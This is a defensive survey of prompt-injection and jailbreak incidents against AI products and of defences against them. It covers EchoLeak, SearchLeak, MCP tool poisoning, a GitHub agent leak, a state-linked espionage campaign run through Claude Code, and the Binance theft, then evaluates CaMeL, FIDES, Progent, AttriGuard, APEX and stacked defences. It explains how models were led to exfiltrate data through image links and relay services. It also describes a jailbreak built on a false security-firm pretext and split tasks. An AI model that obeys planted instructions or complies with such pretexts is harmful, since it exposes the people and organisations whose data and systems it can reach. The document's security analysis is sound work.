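Attacks on real products give less exact success rates than experiments do, but they show how several checks fail one after another in a system that a large company considered safe enough to sell. Most of the well-documented cases are demonstrations, in which researchers attacked their own accounts and told the vendor privately. A demonstration proves that an attack was possible, but not that it harmed anyone. A few other cases were real attacks with victims, and the public usually knows less about those.

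### EchoLeak (researchers' demonstration, 2025)

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the mail and files that employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from a stranger could make it leak that material (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published material without reproducing it, so some of its claims about Microsoft's private filters are inference.

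The outsider had no account at the company and couldn't question its Copilot. The attack went like this:

1. The outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about something at work, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. The model followed the email and wrote confidential details into a web address in its answer.
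4. The program displaying the answer requested that address automatically, as it would to load an image.
5. The request, with the details in it, reached the outsider's server.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. The attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the outsider's email, so an attacker couldn't count on success with any one person.

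The permission layer applied its rules correctly but didn't stop the attack. Copilot could read the email and the files because the employee could. It couldn't send mail by itself, which ruled out the most obvious way to extract the data, so the outsider used the display instead. The attack also had to get past three filters.

| Filter | Purpose | Assumption that failed | What the finders had to know |
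|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Catch incoming text that instructs the model | Such text looks different from business mail | What kind of wording it let through |
| Link redaction | Remove outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter recognises every link that the display does | Which links it missed |
| Browser content policy | Block images from unapproved addresses | Approved services don't pass requests on | Which approved service did |

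The outsider's email got past Microsoft's classifier because it read like a common office request to a human colleague. The classifier would have caught a blunt order to Copilot.

The link filter removed links written in the usual way but missed another form that the display program also turned into a link. It would have caught both forms if it had used the display program's own code to find links. With only these two failures, the employee would still have had to click the link, but automatic image loading made the click unnecessary.

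A website sends the browser a content policy, which lists the addresses from which the page may load images and other material. This is a form of egress control, and it blocked requests to the attacker's own server. But the list included Microsoft services, and one of them would fetch any address it was given. The browser contacted only Microsoft, whose service then contacted the attacker's server. Restricting the browser to approved addresses is a weak limit if a service at one of them will fetch other addresses on request.

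The email also told Copilot not to mention it. The employee would have seen at most something like a broken image, so the attack would have been a covert success in the terms Lee, Kim and Lee use for AgentDojo.

### What the finders of EchoLeak had to know

The researchers needed to know in detail how Copilot handles text, but almost nothing about the victim. They had to know that Copilot retrieves mail from outside the company, that its display loads images, and what gap each filter had. They didn't need its system prompt, its internal tool names or the employee's exact question.

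Anyone with a Copilot subscription could have learned much of this by emailing their own account, asking Copilot about the message and reading the answer. The content policy isn't secret either, because every browser that opens the page receives it. Reddy and Gujral's timeline indicates that the researchers explored one Microsoft service as a relay before settling on another, which suggests that they worked by trial and error. An outsider who couldn't test against Copilot would have had a much harder time.

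This is the situation in which protocol knowledge helps most. Suppose each of three filters stops 95 per cent of attacks written without knowledge of it. If the filters fail independently, such an attack gets past all three with probability

0.05³ = 0.000125

or one time in 8,000. An attacker who has already found a dependable gap in each filter gets past all three nearly every time. The gaps in the link filter and the content policy were of this dependable kind, because ordinary software treats the same input in the same way each time. Only the classifier and the model left anything to chance.

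### What the fix changed

Microsoft began repairing EchoLeak in April 2025, deployed a fix on its own servers in May and disclosed the vulnerability on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, but only the researchers who found it are known to have used it.

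The paper reports that Copilot now strips embedded images and the kind of link its filter had missed from incoming outside mail. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. Neither change makes the model better at recognising whose instructions it is reading. The first closes a particular gap, while the second addresses the cause more directly, because an outsider's email can't steer an answer if the model never reads it. However, a summary of an employee's weekly mail would then omit the outside messages.

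Reddy and Gujral also list which defences they expect to stop such an attack. They expect limits on outgoing requests, such as a strict content policy, to prevent the leak even if the model follows the email. They don't expect marking outside text to be enough. Their reasoning fits the experiments on filters. However, a note under their table refers to "our tests", while elsewhere they state that they ran no experiments, so the table shows their reasoning rather than test results.

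### SearchLeak (researchers' demonstration, 2026)

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) disclosed a similar attack chain in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, calendars and files. The attack began with one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot then searched the employee's data and leaked part of what it found. Tools that block links to suspicious websites would have allowed this link, because the website was Microsoft's own.

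Unlike EchoLeak, the attack entered through a search link, which can contain the search terms. Copilot treated those terms as a prompt. Varonis had already used this kind of entry against Copilot Personal in an attack called Reprompt, and CoSnitch later used a similar one against the same product. As with the group chats in *LivePI*, the harness presented an outsider's text as the user's own, so the model's ranking of sources offered no protection.

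Microsoft's output filter then ran too late. It neutralised dangerous formatting only after Copilot had finished its answer, but the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so the browser had already sent its request when the filter ran. As in EchoLeak, the request went to an approved Microsoft service, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, as critical. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that it scored 6.5 on the standard ten-point severity scale, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak, and attributes the lower score to the click the attack required. The click may be a small obstacle, since employees have good reason to trust a link to Microsoft. The data within reach included one-time login codes and password-reset links in the inbox, which could have given an attacker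 access to other accounts.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and has no evidence of malicious use. Varonis recommends sanitizing a model's output when it is displayed and checking allowlists for services that fetch URLs on request.

### Which failures were new

Most of the failures in both chains would be familiar to a web-security engineer who had never seen a language model.

| Failure | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | Older than language models? |
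|---|---|---|---|
| Model follows an outsider's text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text in a link runs as the user's prompt | No | Yes | Partly |
| Filter misses a form that the display accepts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filter runs after the display has acted | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approved service relays a request | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Websites have long had to treat the contents of a link as untrusted, but a conventional search engine would only have searched for the words in the link, while Copilot could act on them. Engineers call the relay problem server-side request forgery, and Varonis notes that it has been around for more than a decade.

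Varonis argues that each weakness in SearchLeak was necessary and that the injected prompt made the older ones exploitable. This seems right, because an outsider could use the relay only by getting an address containing private data onto the employee's screen, and the model both found the data and wrote the address.

If every weakness was necessary, repairing any one of them would have stopped the attack. The old weaknesses have exact repairs, such as making the filter run before the display or taking a relaying service off the approved list, but no comparable repair makes a model ignore every planted instruction.

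Microsoft's record on the relay is less encouraging. Aim Security published EchoLeak in June 2025, and a year later Varonis reported the same weakness in a different approved service. Microsoft may have fixed the first service without reviewing the other approved services, or it may have decided that too many features depended on them.

### Tool providers (researchers' demonstrations, 2025)

An attacker who provides a tool can reach the model more reliably than an outsider who sends email, which the agent may never read. The harness puts the tool's description in the model's context before the user has asked for anything. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) described attacks that hide instructions in these descriptions, which the company called tool poisoning. The notification named Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the coding program Cursor among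 those susceptible.

A poisoned tool can do harm without running. Suppose the company connects the mail assistant to a currency converter from an unknown provider. Text in the converter's description could change how the model uses `send_mail`, for example by making it add a recipient to every message. The mail server would be uncompromised, the assistant's token valid and the call well formed. Restricting the converter's permissions would not help, because the harm is done through another provider's tool.

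The user is unlikely to notice because, as Invariant researcher lbeurerkellner (2025) points out, programs typically hide tool descriptions. Reading the description once might not be enough. The programmer Willison warns that tools can change after the user has approved them, and that malicious servers can override or intercept calls to a trusted server.

The model doesn't stop this attack because it treats a tool's description as guidance from a trusted source. Permissions don't stop it either, because the user approves a tool by name and that approval covers whatever the description contains. A harness could store each approved description and ask the user to approve the tool again if the description changes. This would detect any change, but it would protect only users who read the original description carefully.

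In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated another attack in which the tool provider was honest. The attack used the official MCP server of GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public project. The researchers planted instructions in an issue and had a user ask an agent to look through the project's open issues. The agent read the instructions, opened the user's private projects and published information from them in a proposed change to the public project.

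The GitHub server worked as designed. The user's token covered both private and public projects, so each read and write was within its scope, and the leak came only from their combination. An attacker needed to know that the user owned a public project and used an agent on it, but not how the agent worked. A token limited to the public project would have prevented the leak. A rule that an agent may use only one project per session would also have prevented it, but would hinder programmers whose work spans several.

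### What changed in MCP

Model Context Protocol has revised its specification several times since those demonstrations.

| Revision | Change relevant to these attacks |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Clients must specify which server a token is for |
| November 2025 | Servers can ask for further scopes when a task needs them |
| July 2026 | Stronger authorization rules, and interfaces that a host can review in advance |

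According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, the June revision was meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, and it came with new security guidance. However, neither of Invariant's attacks required stealing a token.

The change in the Model Context Protocol's November revision would have helped more in the GitHub case. An agent could start with access to public projects only and request private access when the user gave it work on a private project. The benefit shrinks as the agent accumulates permissions.

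The July 2026 revision allows tools to supply small interactive interfaces, such as forms. According to Model Context Protocol, tools declare the templates for these beforehand so that the host can check them, and any action started in an interface goes through the same audit and consent steps as a direct tool call. Poisoned tool descriptions call for a similar advance review, but protection against them still depends on the host and on the person who decides to connect a server.

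### A state-sponsored group using Claude Code (real attack, 2025)

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a case in which the agent worked for the attacker, whereas in all the attacks above it worked for the victim. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

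The group set the agent's permissions and chose its tools, most of them ordinary programs for testing network security, which it connected through MCP. Nobody on the user's side wanted to block a tool call, and no company filter checked what the agent sent out, so the model's refusals were the only one of the three layers that could block the attack. The victims had passwords and firewalls, but those guard against intruders in general and don't check an agent's tool calls.

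The group got past Claude's safeguards by falsely claiming to work for a security firm carrying out defensive tests, and by dividing the operation into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. This was a jailbreak without injection, and the divided tasks resemble the chains in the STAC experiment.

A model has little basis for judging whether a user who claims to be running an authorised security test is telling the truth, because genuine testers make the same requests and the model can't see the contract that authorises their work. A provider could ask for proof of authorisation before unlocking the riskier abilities, so the decision would depend on an ordinary records check instead of the model.

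Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. The estimate is rough, because only Anthropic had the full logs and the percentage depends on how one counts "work". The agent's mistakes also slowed the group down. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

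Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. Provider monitoring is therefore another obstacle for a malicious user, though in this case it took effect only after some of the break-ins. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers wouldn't face this obstacle.

Protocol knowledge hardly matters to an attacker who, like this group, assembles the tools and sets the permissions itself. The group only had to find out which pretext would get the model to comply.

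### Criminal use in 2026

There is still little evidence that criminals attack other people's agents. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing indirect prompt injection tools to target agents. An earlier web scan by Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of pages with planted instructions. Neither finding shows how often attacks on companies' agents succeed, and victims might never notice a covert attack.

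There is more concrete evidence that intruders use agents of their own. *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026), a column by a Korean lawyer, cites a case that Google published in September 2026. An attacker who had got into a cloud system used AI to plan, build and run a large theft of login credentials in under six hours. AI made a conventional attack faster, and the attack did not depend on a failure of any agent belonging to the victim.

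### The Binance theft (real attack, 2026)

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies it. One step in the theft went through Binance's own AI tools, which makes this the largest known theft in which a victim's AI played some part.

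Binance published its account on 3 November. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) give this sequence:

1. In June, an engineer on the wallet team was looking for an AI coding product and downloaded a tampered installer. Binance replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
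2. In September, a false recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a coding test to a work computer. It contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and internal AI tools to reach the devices of two wallet engineers. On one of them they found a token with permission to deploy software.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

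The transfers bypassed the usual withdrawal process. The thieves emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP in four minutes, then took bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or blocked about $2.85 billion.

The theft is hard to classify as a jailbreak or an injection. EconoTimes mentions neither, and the attackers may not have needed either. Someone who controls an engineer's computer can give an internal AI tool instructions as that engineer, which puts an outsider in the position of a dishonest employee. If the request looks like normal engineering work, nothing about it would trigger a refusal. The attackers could also have learned how the tool worked by using it, as any employee would.

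On this reading, permissions were the layer that failed. The tools, or the account behind them, could reach the wallet engineers' devices, and a token on one of those devices could be used to deploy software. How much the AI contributed is uncertain, because an ordinary remote-administration program with the same access might have worked as well.

### The dispute over AI's role at Binance

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The other elements were a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, none of which required an AI model. He considers it the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI.

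Other experts suspect that the attackers used AI as well. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that specialists interviewed by Bloomberg pointed to the growing complexity and precision of recent attacks and think North Korean groups may use models to research targets and deceive employees. Despite the article's headline, nobody has confirmed this. 이 also thinks it very likely that the thieves used AI hacking tools, because they got into one of the world's best-defended exchanges. That inference is weak, since skilled groups broke into well-defended institutions long before such tools existed, as when hackers took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016.

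The speed of the theft is better evidence of automation than of AI. Eric Jardine of the analysis company Chainalysis told Sabin (2026), in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*, that the transfers were too frequent and too large for a person to have approved each one. But a simple script can also make thousands of transfers. According to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026), the company Elliptic found that the thieves then moved the money at regular intervals and in preset amounts, and repeatedly retried failed operations. Conventional programs typically behave this way. Elliptic's Tom Robinson concluded that the laundering was clearly automated, but found no evidence that an AI agent was making decisions.

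Elliptic's analysis covers only the movement of the money. An attacker could have used a model to write the recruiter's messages and an ordinary script to launder the proceeds, and the blockchain records would look the same. Segal's position is therefore compatible with Elliptic's. It is also compatible with the suspicions of Bloomberg's experts if he means only that the attackers could have managed without AI.

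*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) makes a further exaggeration by attributing the theft in its headline to employees who were "vibe coding" (writing software by instructing an AI). In the June incident, the engineer's mistake was to install a tampered program, and an AI product was only the bait. The attackers gained useful information from that incident, but they got into the network through the coding test in September.

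Segal's main advice, which has little to do with AI, is to run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. This would have contained the malicious coding test. He also suggests promising employees that they won't be punished for reporting that they ran malicious code, because someone who was secretly looking for another job has a reason to keep quiet.

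Binance has rebuilt the affected wallet system and its internal AI tools, replaced devices and disabled the credentials involved. It plans to invite outside experts to review the incident but has set no date. A useful review would establish what the AI tools did on 20 October, under whose account they did it, and whether the same steps would have worked without the tools.

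## Defences built for an attacker who knows them

EchoLeak worked because its finders had learned what each of Copilot's filters missed. Some newer designs aim for guarantees that hold even if the attacker has read the code. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before any outside text arrives, FIDES labels data and limits where it may go, and Progent checks every tool call against rules the model can't override. None of these designs guarantees that the agent is safe in every respect, and each has drawbacks.

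### CaMeL: planning before reading

A group including Debenedetti, who led the work on AgentDojo, published CaMeL in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models. A planner chooses the actions without ever reading untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. CaMeL adds tags that record where each value came from and who may read it.

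Suppose the employee tells the mail assistant to send the contract to the address in the lawyer's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The planner reads the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
email = search_mail("latest message from the lawyer")
address = extract(email, "address for the contract")
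contract = read_file("contract-2026.pdf")
send_mail(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the email in a variable. The planner doesn't see the contents.
3. The `extract` line gives the email to the quarantined model, which returns an address.
4. The interpreter opens the contract and tags it with its permitted readers, perhaps the employee, the legal department and the lawyer's firm.
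5. Before `send_mail` runs, a policy written in ordinary code checks whether the recipient is a permitted reader. If not, the interpreter blocks the call.

Suppose the search returns a stranger's forgery instead of the lawyer's email. If the forgery asks for the payroll file too, nothing happens, because no line of the program opens that file and the planner never reads the request. But the forgery can change `address`, because the quarantined model reads the forged email. The tags and the policy at step 5 would then stop the contract from going to the stranger. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that splitting the agent in two doesn't by itself protect values like `address`.

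A planted instruction can do more when the task involves free text. If the employee wants a summary of the week's email sent to a manager, the program fixes the recipient, but the quarantined model writes the summary. A stranger's email could make that model leave out a complaint or misstate a price, and the policy would let the summary through because the manager is allowed to read it. A planted instruction can't change text that the planner writes itself. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such designs mathematically, gives the example of an email whose subject and body come from the planner's code.

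*The Framing Gap* (2026) rebuilt the core of CaMeL, without its full system of tags, and tested it against injections reworded to look less like attacks. The reworded injections got past a model trained to resist injections, but none got past the separation between planner and reader. The reader in that test never had access to the secret the attacker wanted, so the result confirms that the separation works as designed but doesn't measure how well it would protect data the reader needs.

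CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the request is honest, the tools are trustworthy, and the tags and policies are correct. CaMeL also can't do some tasks. If the employee says "do whatever the print shop's email asks", the planner can't write the program, because the steps are in the email.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that chooses its actions one at a time and can therefore react to some of what it finds. Every piece of data has a label saying whether it is trusted and who may read it. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then

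readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

and *z* is untrusted if either *x* or *y* is. For example, if legal and finance may read the contract, and finance and sales may read an invoice, only finance may read a note based on both.

The planner's context has a label too. Once the planner reads a stranger's email, its later decisions count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, which the planner can pass to tools without reading them. The planner can also send a narrow question to a quarantined model, such as whether an email requests a meeting, and restrict the answer to yes or no. That answer is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it, although a stranger could still get a false meeting into the calendar.

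Ordinary software then applies two kinds of rule to tool calls:

- **Trusted action:** the decision to make the call must come from a trusted context.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it.

A company can require both rules for sending mail, or only the first so that an employee can deliberately share a file with someone new.

The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that secret data can't flow directly to a place its label forbids. It doesn't cover what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes. For example, a scheduling assistant's choice of slot could still hint at a confidential interview. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would forbid almost any outward action after the agent had read a secret. They also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the guarantee doesn't cover poisoned tools.

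On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an agent with no defence, 20 against one with the tool filter and none against one with FIDES. When the researchers turned off the policy checks but kept the hidden variables, 21 succeeded, because the planner could open a variable and then act on what it read.

The zero depends on which fields are labelled untrusted. Costa and colleagues gave that label to every field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. A real company doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use, so it must work out for itself which ones an outsider can write to.

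The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right actions depend on what the agent finds.

| Environment | No defence | Labels and policy, nothing hidden | FIDES | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
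| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES lowered task completion from about 82 to 52 per cent, weighted by the number of tasks. Some of that loss was intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to prevent. Most of the rest came from GPT-4o mishandling the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the agent completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks under FIDES.

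### Progent: permissions that can't grow unnoticed

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent's planning alone and put a policy between the agent and its tools. Because the policy can change during a task, Progent can handle the print shop request that CaMeL can't:

1. From the employee's request alone, a model writes a first policy. It allows `search_mail`, and only for messages from the print shop.
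2. The shop's email asks for a copy of the purchase order. The model proposes a new policy that also allows opening that file and sending mail to the shop.
3. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the two policies. The new one allows calls that the old one didn't, so it needs approval.
4. Ordinary code checks each tool call against the current policy and blocks anything that no rule allows.

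If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, an update to *P*′ can take effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if a planted instruction completely misleads the model that writes the policy. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful use of a call the policy already allows, or a false statement in the agent's reply. This is why Progent blocked so few of the poisoned calls in Amazon's tests. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the protection depends on how good the policy is, and that a poisoned tool result may cause an update to loosen the policy. Requiring approval prevents this only if the approver notices that the update loosens the policy.

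Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo with GPT-4o from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed almost as many tasks. In this test, the researchers automatically approved every policy expansion to simulate a careless user. This removed the formal guarantee, so the 1.0 per cent mostly reflects how well the model wrote and updated the policies. When a person with strong security awareness reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of updates needed approval, few enough that a reviewer might read them properly.

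Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks aimed at the policy updates, again approving everything, and reported only a marginal increase in successful attacks. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

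### The same rule in the prompt and outside it

A company could instead write its rules in the system prompt, which is cheaper. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested both approaches on agents that manage files. The attacker used a record placed in the agent's memory to claim authority to delete a protected directory.

Instructions in the system prompt did help. When they forbade deletion, agents called the delete tool in 1.76 per cent of trials. With a permissive prompt, the most effective attack wording succeeded 40 to 100 per cent of the time on vulnerable models, though the two tests used different attack wordings. Defences written into the prompt worked on only some models, and rewording the attack could defeat them.

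Leong's external monitor accepted only signed memory records and limited each deletion to the files that an access token covered. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. In 600 further trials, agents tried 83 times to delete something outside their token's scope and never succeeded. A check that only compared the text of file paths would have allowed 34 of those attempts.

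The code did what it should on the tested cases, but Leong doesn't present these numbers as a measure of resistance to a determined attacker. A separate set of 473 attacks exposed one flaw in the monitor, which has since been fixed. The monitor also couldn't tell whether a permitted deletion was wanted. When the attacker worked through a program with a valid token, deletions within the token's scope went ahead in 31 of 42 trials. This is the confused deputy problem Hardy described, except that the program has authority over fewer files.

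### AttriGuard: would the agent have done this anyway?

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read everything and then tests what caused each tool call. Before a call runs, AttriGuard repeats the step that produced it, with the same user request and history but with the outside text rewritten to weaken any instructions in it. If the agent no longer makes the call, AttriGuard blocks it. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, instead replaces the user's request and keeps the outside text.

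If the mail assistant tries to send the contract to a stranger while summarising email, it should not repeat that call in the second run, because nothing in the employee's request requires it. A call that sends the contract to the lawyer should appear in both runs if the employee asked for it. Weakening the text too much would remove facts that the task needs, so AttriGuard tries several levels of weakening. It also allows small differences between the runs, since model output varies, but tries to catch a changed recipient.

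No static attack succeeded against AttriGuard in tests on two benchmarks with four models. Agents using it completed about 3 per cent fewer ordinary tasks and used about twice as many tokens. The researchers then gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence, the user's task and the result of each attempt. With Gemini 2.5 as the agent's model, this attacker succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time against AttriGuard and 29.5 to 82.0 per cent of the time against the other defences in the same test.

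That is a very good result against a well-informed attacker, but He and colleagues do not claim a proof. The planner still reads untrusted text, and an attacker might find wording that survives the rewriting.

### APEX: a contract checked at execution

*APEX* (2026), like CaMeL, decides what the user's request authorises before the agent acts, but it does not fix the order of the steps. It compiles a contract from the request alone, listing which actions the agent may take and where each argument may come from. For the mail assistant, the contract might allow one message to the lawyer, with the address taken from the company directory. When the agent proposes that message, APEX traces the address through its records of earlier tool calls and rejects the message if the address came from anywhere else.

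APEX also plants unique markers in parts of outside text that legitimate work shouldn't draw on. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the agent has used information that the task didn't call for.

The agent's model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On AgentDojo, APEX reduced the attack success rate from 17.0 per cent to zero. The agent completed 86.6 per cent of ordinary tasks with APEX, compared with 88.7 per cent without a defence. The next table gives attack success rates under adaptive attack on three other benchmarks. MCPTox poisons tool descriptions, and SkillInject poisons "skills", packages of instructions and code that an agent can load.

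| Benchmark | No defence | Better of two other defences | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 86.3% | 26.3% (CaMeL) | 0% |
| MCPTox | 53.9% | 7.9% (MCPGuard) | 0% |
| SkillInject | 47.7% | 2.3% (TaskShield) | 0% |

The SkillInject percentages are all consistent with a set of 44 cases. With zero successes in 44 cases, the true success rate could still be as high as 6.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. In the full SkillInject benchmark, 0.56 per cent of ordinary attacks succeeded.

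CaMeL's guarantee may have held despite its 26.3 per cent attack success rate on ASB. CaMeL assumes that tools are trustworthy, but ASB adds the attacker's tools to the list the agent can use. CaMeL's planner may have picked a malicious tool because the description suited the task, which would count as a successful attack without breaking the guarantee.

On ASB, removing the contract check let 57.6 per cent of ordinary attacks succeed, while removing the markers made no difference. On MCPTox, removing the markers raised the attack success rate from zero to 6.5 per cent. APEX's guarantee depends on the contract matching the request and, where several values would fit, on a model picking the right one. It doesn't cover harm that the request permits, such as a misleading reply when the employee has asked the assistant to answer an email based on its contents.

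### Stacking defences

Since each defence misses something, companies often use several. *Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 defences work together in more than 26,000 agent runs, most of them on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tailored attacks in the table accounted for every defence in the stack and their order.

| Defences | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Tailored attack success |
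|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | not applicable |
| Delimiters and tool filter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Action check and text cleaner | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| Four defences | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

The four-defence stack did best against static attacks, but it completed just 2 of 40 ordinary tasks and resisted tailored attacks no better than the pair of defences that completed 31. The researchers wrote separate attacks for each stack, so small differences in the last column mean little. Their automated search, which could revise its attack up to five times, found at least one way past each of the three stacks.

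Using the action check and text cleaner together also increased the average time per task from 15 seconds with no defence to 935 seconds.

Thirty of the four-defence stack's 38 failures came from interactions between defences that worked when used alone. One defence added a marker to all untrusted text, including a file's ID, so the next tool couldn't find the file. In another stack, a paraphrasing defence reworded a message that the user wanted posted word for word.

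Chen and colleagues fixed one such problem in the four-defence stack by recording where each piece of cleaned text came from. Completion rose from 5 to 35 per cent, and still no static attack succeeded. They then wrote up their repairs as rules and had OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, use them to repair six stacks that the rules weren't based on. Those stacks completed every ordinary task, compared with 85.4 per cent when Codex had only the source code. Better engineering can therefore recover some of the task completion lost to layered defences, and agents can do much of that work.

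### What CaMeL costs in other people's tests

Three of these studies ran CaMeL as a comparison.

| Study and benchmark | Completed with no defence | Completed with CaMeL | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *APEX*, AgentDojo | 88.7% | 76.3% | not given |
| *APEX*, ASB | 88.2% | 88.2% | not given |
| He and colleagues, AgentDojo and ASB | not given | about 20% lower | about 5 times |
| Chen and colleagues, AgentDojo | 80.0% | 30.0% | 4.86 times |

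Model providers generally charge by the token, so the last two rows suggest a model bill of roughly five times the usual amount. The drop in the task completion rate is much less certain, ranging from zero to 50 percentage points.

The 30 per cent figure may be unfair to CaMeL. In the same study, its agent never called a tool that could change anything in 240 attacked runs, although many AgentDojo tasks ask the agent to send, book or pay for something. This suggests the setup hardly worked with this model. The researchers in all three studies were also promoting other defences, so they had less reason to tune CaMeL than its inventors would have.

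Other designs also reduce task completion more on some benchmarks than on others. In the APEX study, an agent defended by Progent completed 87.6 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, almost as many as an undefended agent. On ASB it completed only 52.9 per cent, compared with 88.2 per cent for the undefended agent.

### Tests that fail silently

The four-defence stack got a perfect score on static attacks because the agent could barely act. Bugs in testing tools can also produce good scores without showing an error. In the benchmark Shaw audited, most attacks never reached the agent because the software planted an attack only if a free-text field matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise, it ran the test with no new attack and still counted the result.

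The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted, even if the user's task needed the same tool. On 258 recorded runs, this method gave an attack success rate of 21.7 per cent, when the true rate was 1.2 per cent. Such an error makes agents look worse than they are, and it can also exaggerate the benefit of a defence. A defence that removed the tool would appear to cut the success rate from 21.7 per cent to zero, although only about three of the attacks had really succeeded.

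Scoring errors can also make a defence look weaker than it is. AgentDojo's checker counted 12 successful injections against a version of FIDES that hid all untrusted data, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found none was real. In tests with the policy checks turned on, the checker sometimes counted a call as a successful injection even though the policy had blocked it. Shi and colleagues corrected a similar fault by hand. These corrections seem reasonable, though it would be better if people other than a defence's designers made them.

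Even when the scoring is honest, an attack's measured success rate depends on what counts as success. Leong scored the same 14,294 trials in three ways. Attacks succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time if the call had to name the protected directory, 12.9 per cent if deleting a parent directory also counted, and 20.2 per cent if any deletion did. Leong's paper also withdraws a conclusion from its first version, which had used keywords to detect when a model recognised a forged record, although most of the matched phrases meant the opposite.

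Shaw's replacement software will not start if there is nowhere to insert an attack, if the user's task would never lead the agent to the attack, or if the attacker's goal could never be scored as achieved. It saves every tool call with its arguments so that others can rescore the runs. A company testing a defence can do a simpler version of the startup checks by first confirming that some attacks succeed with the defence off, and that the agent still finishes its ordinary work with the defence on.

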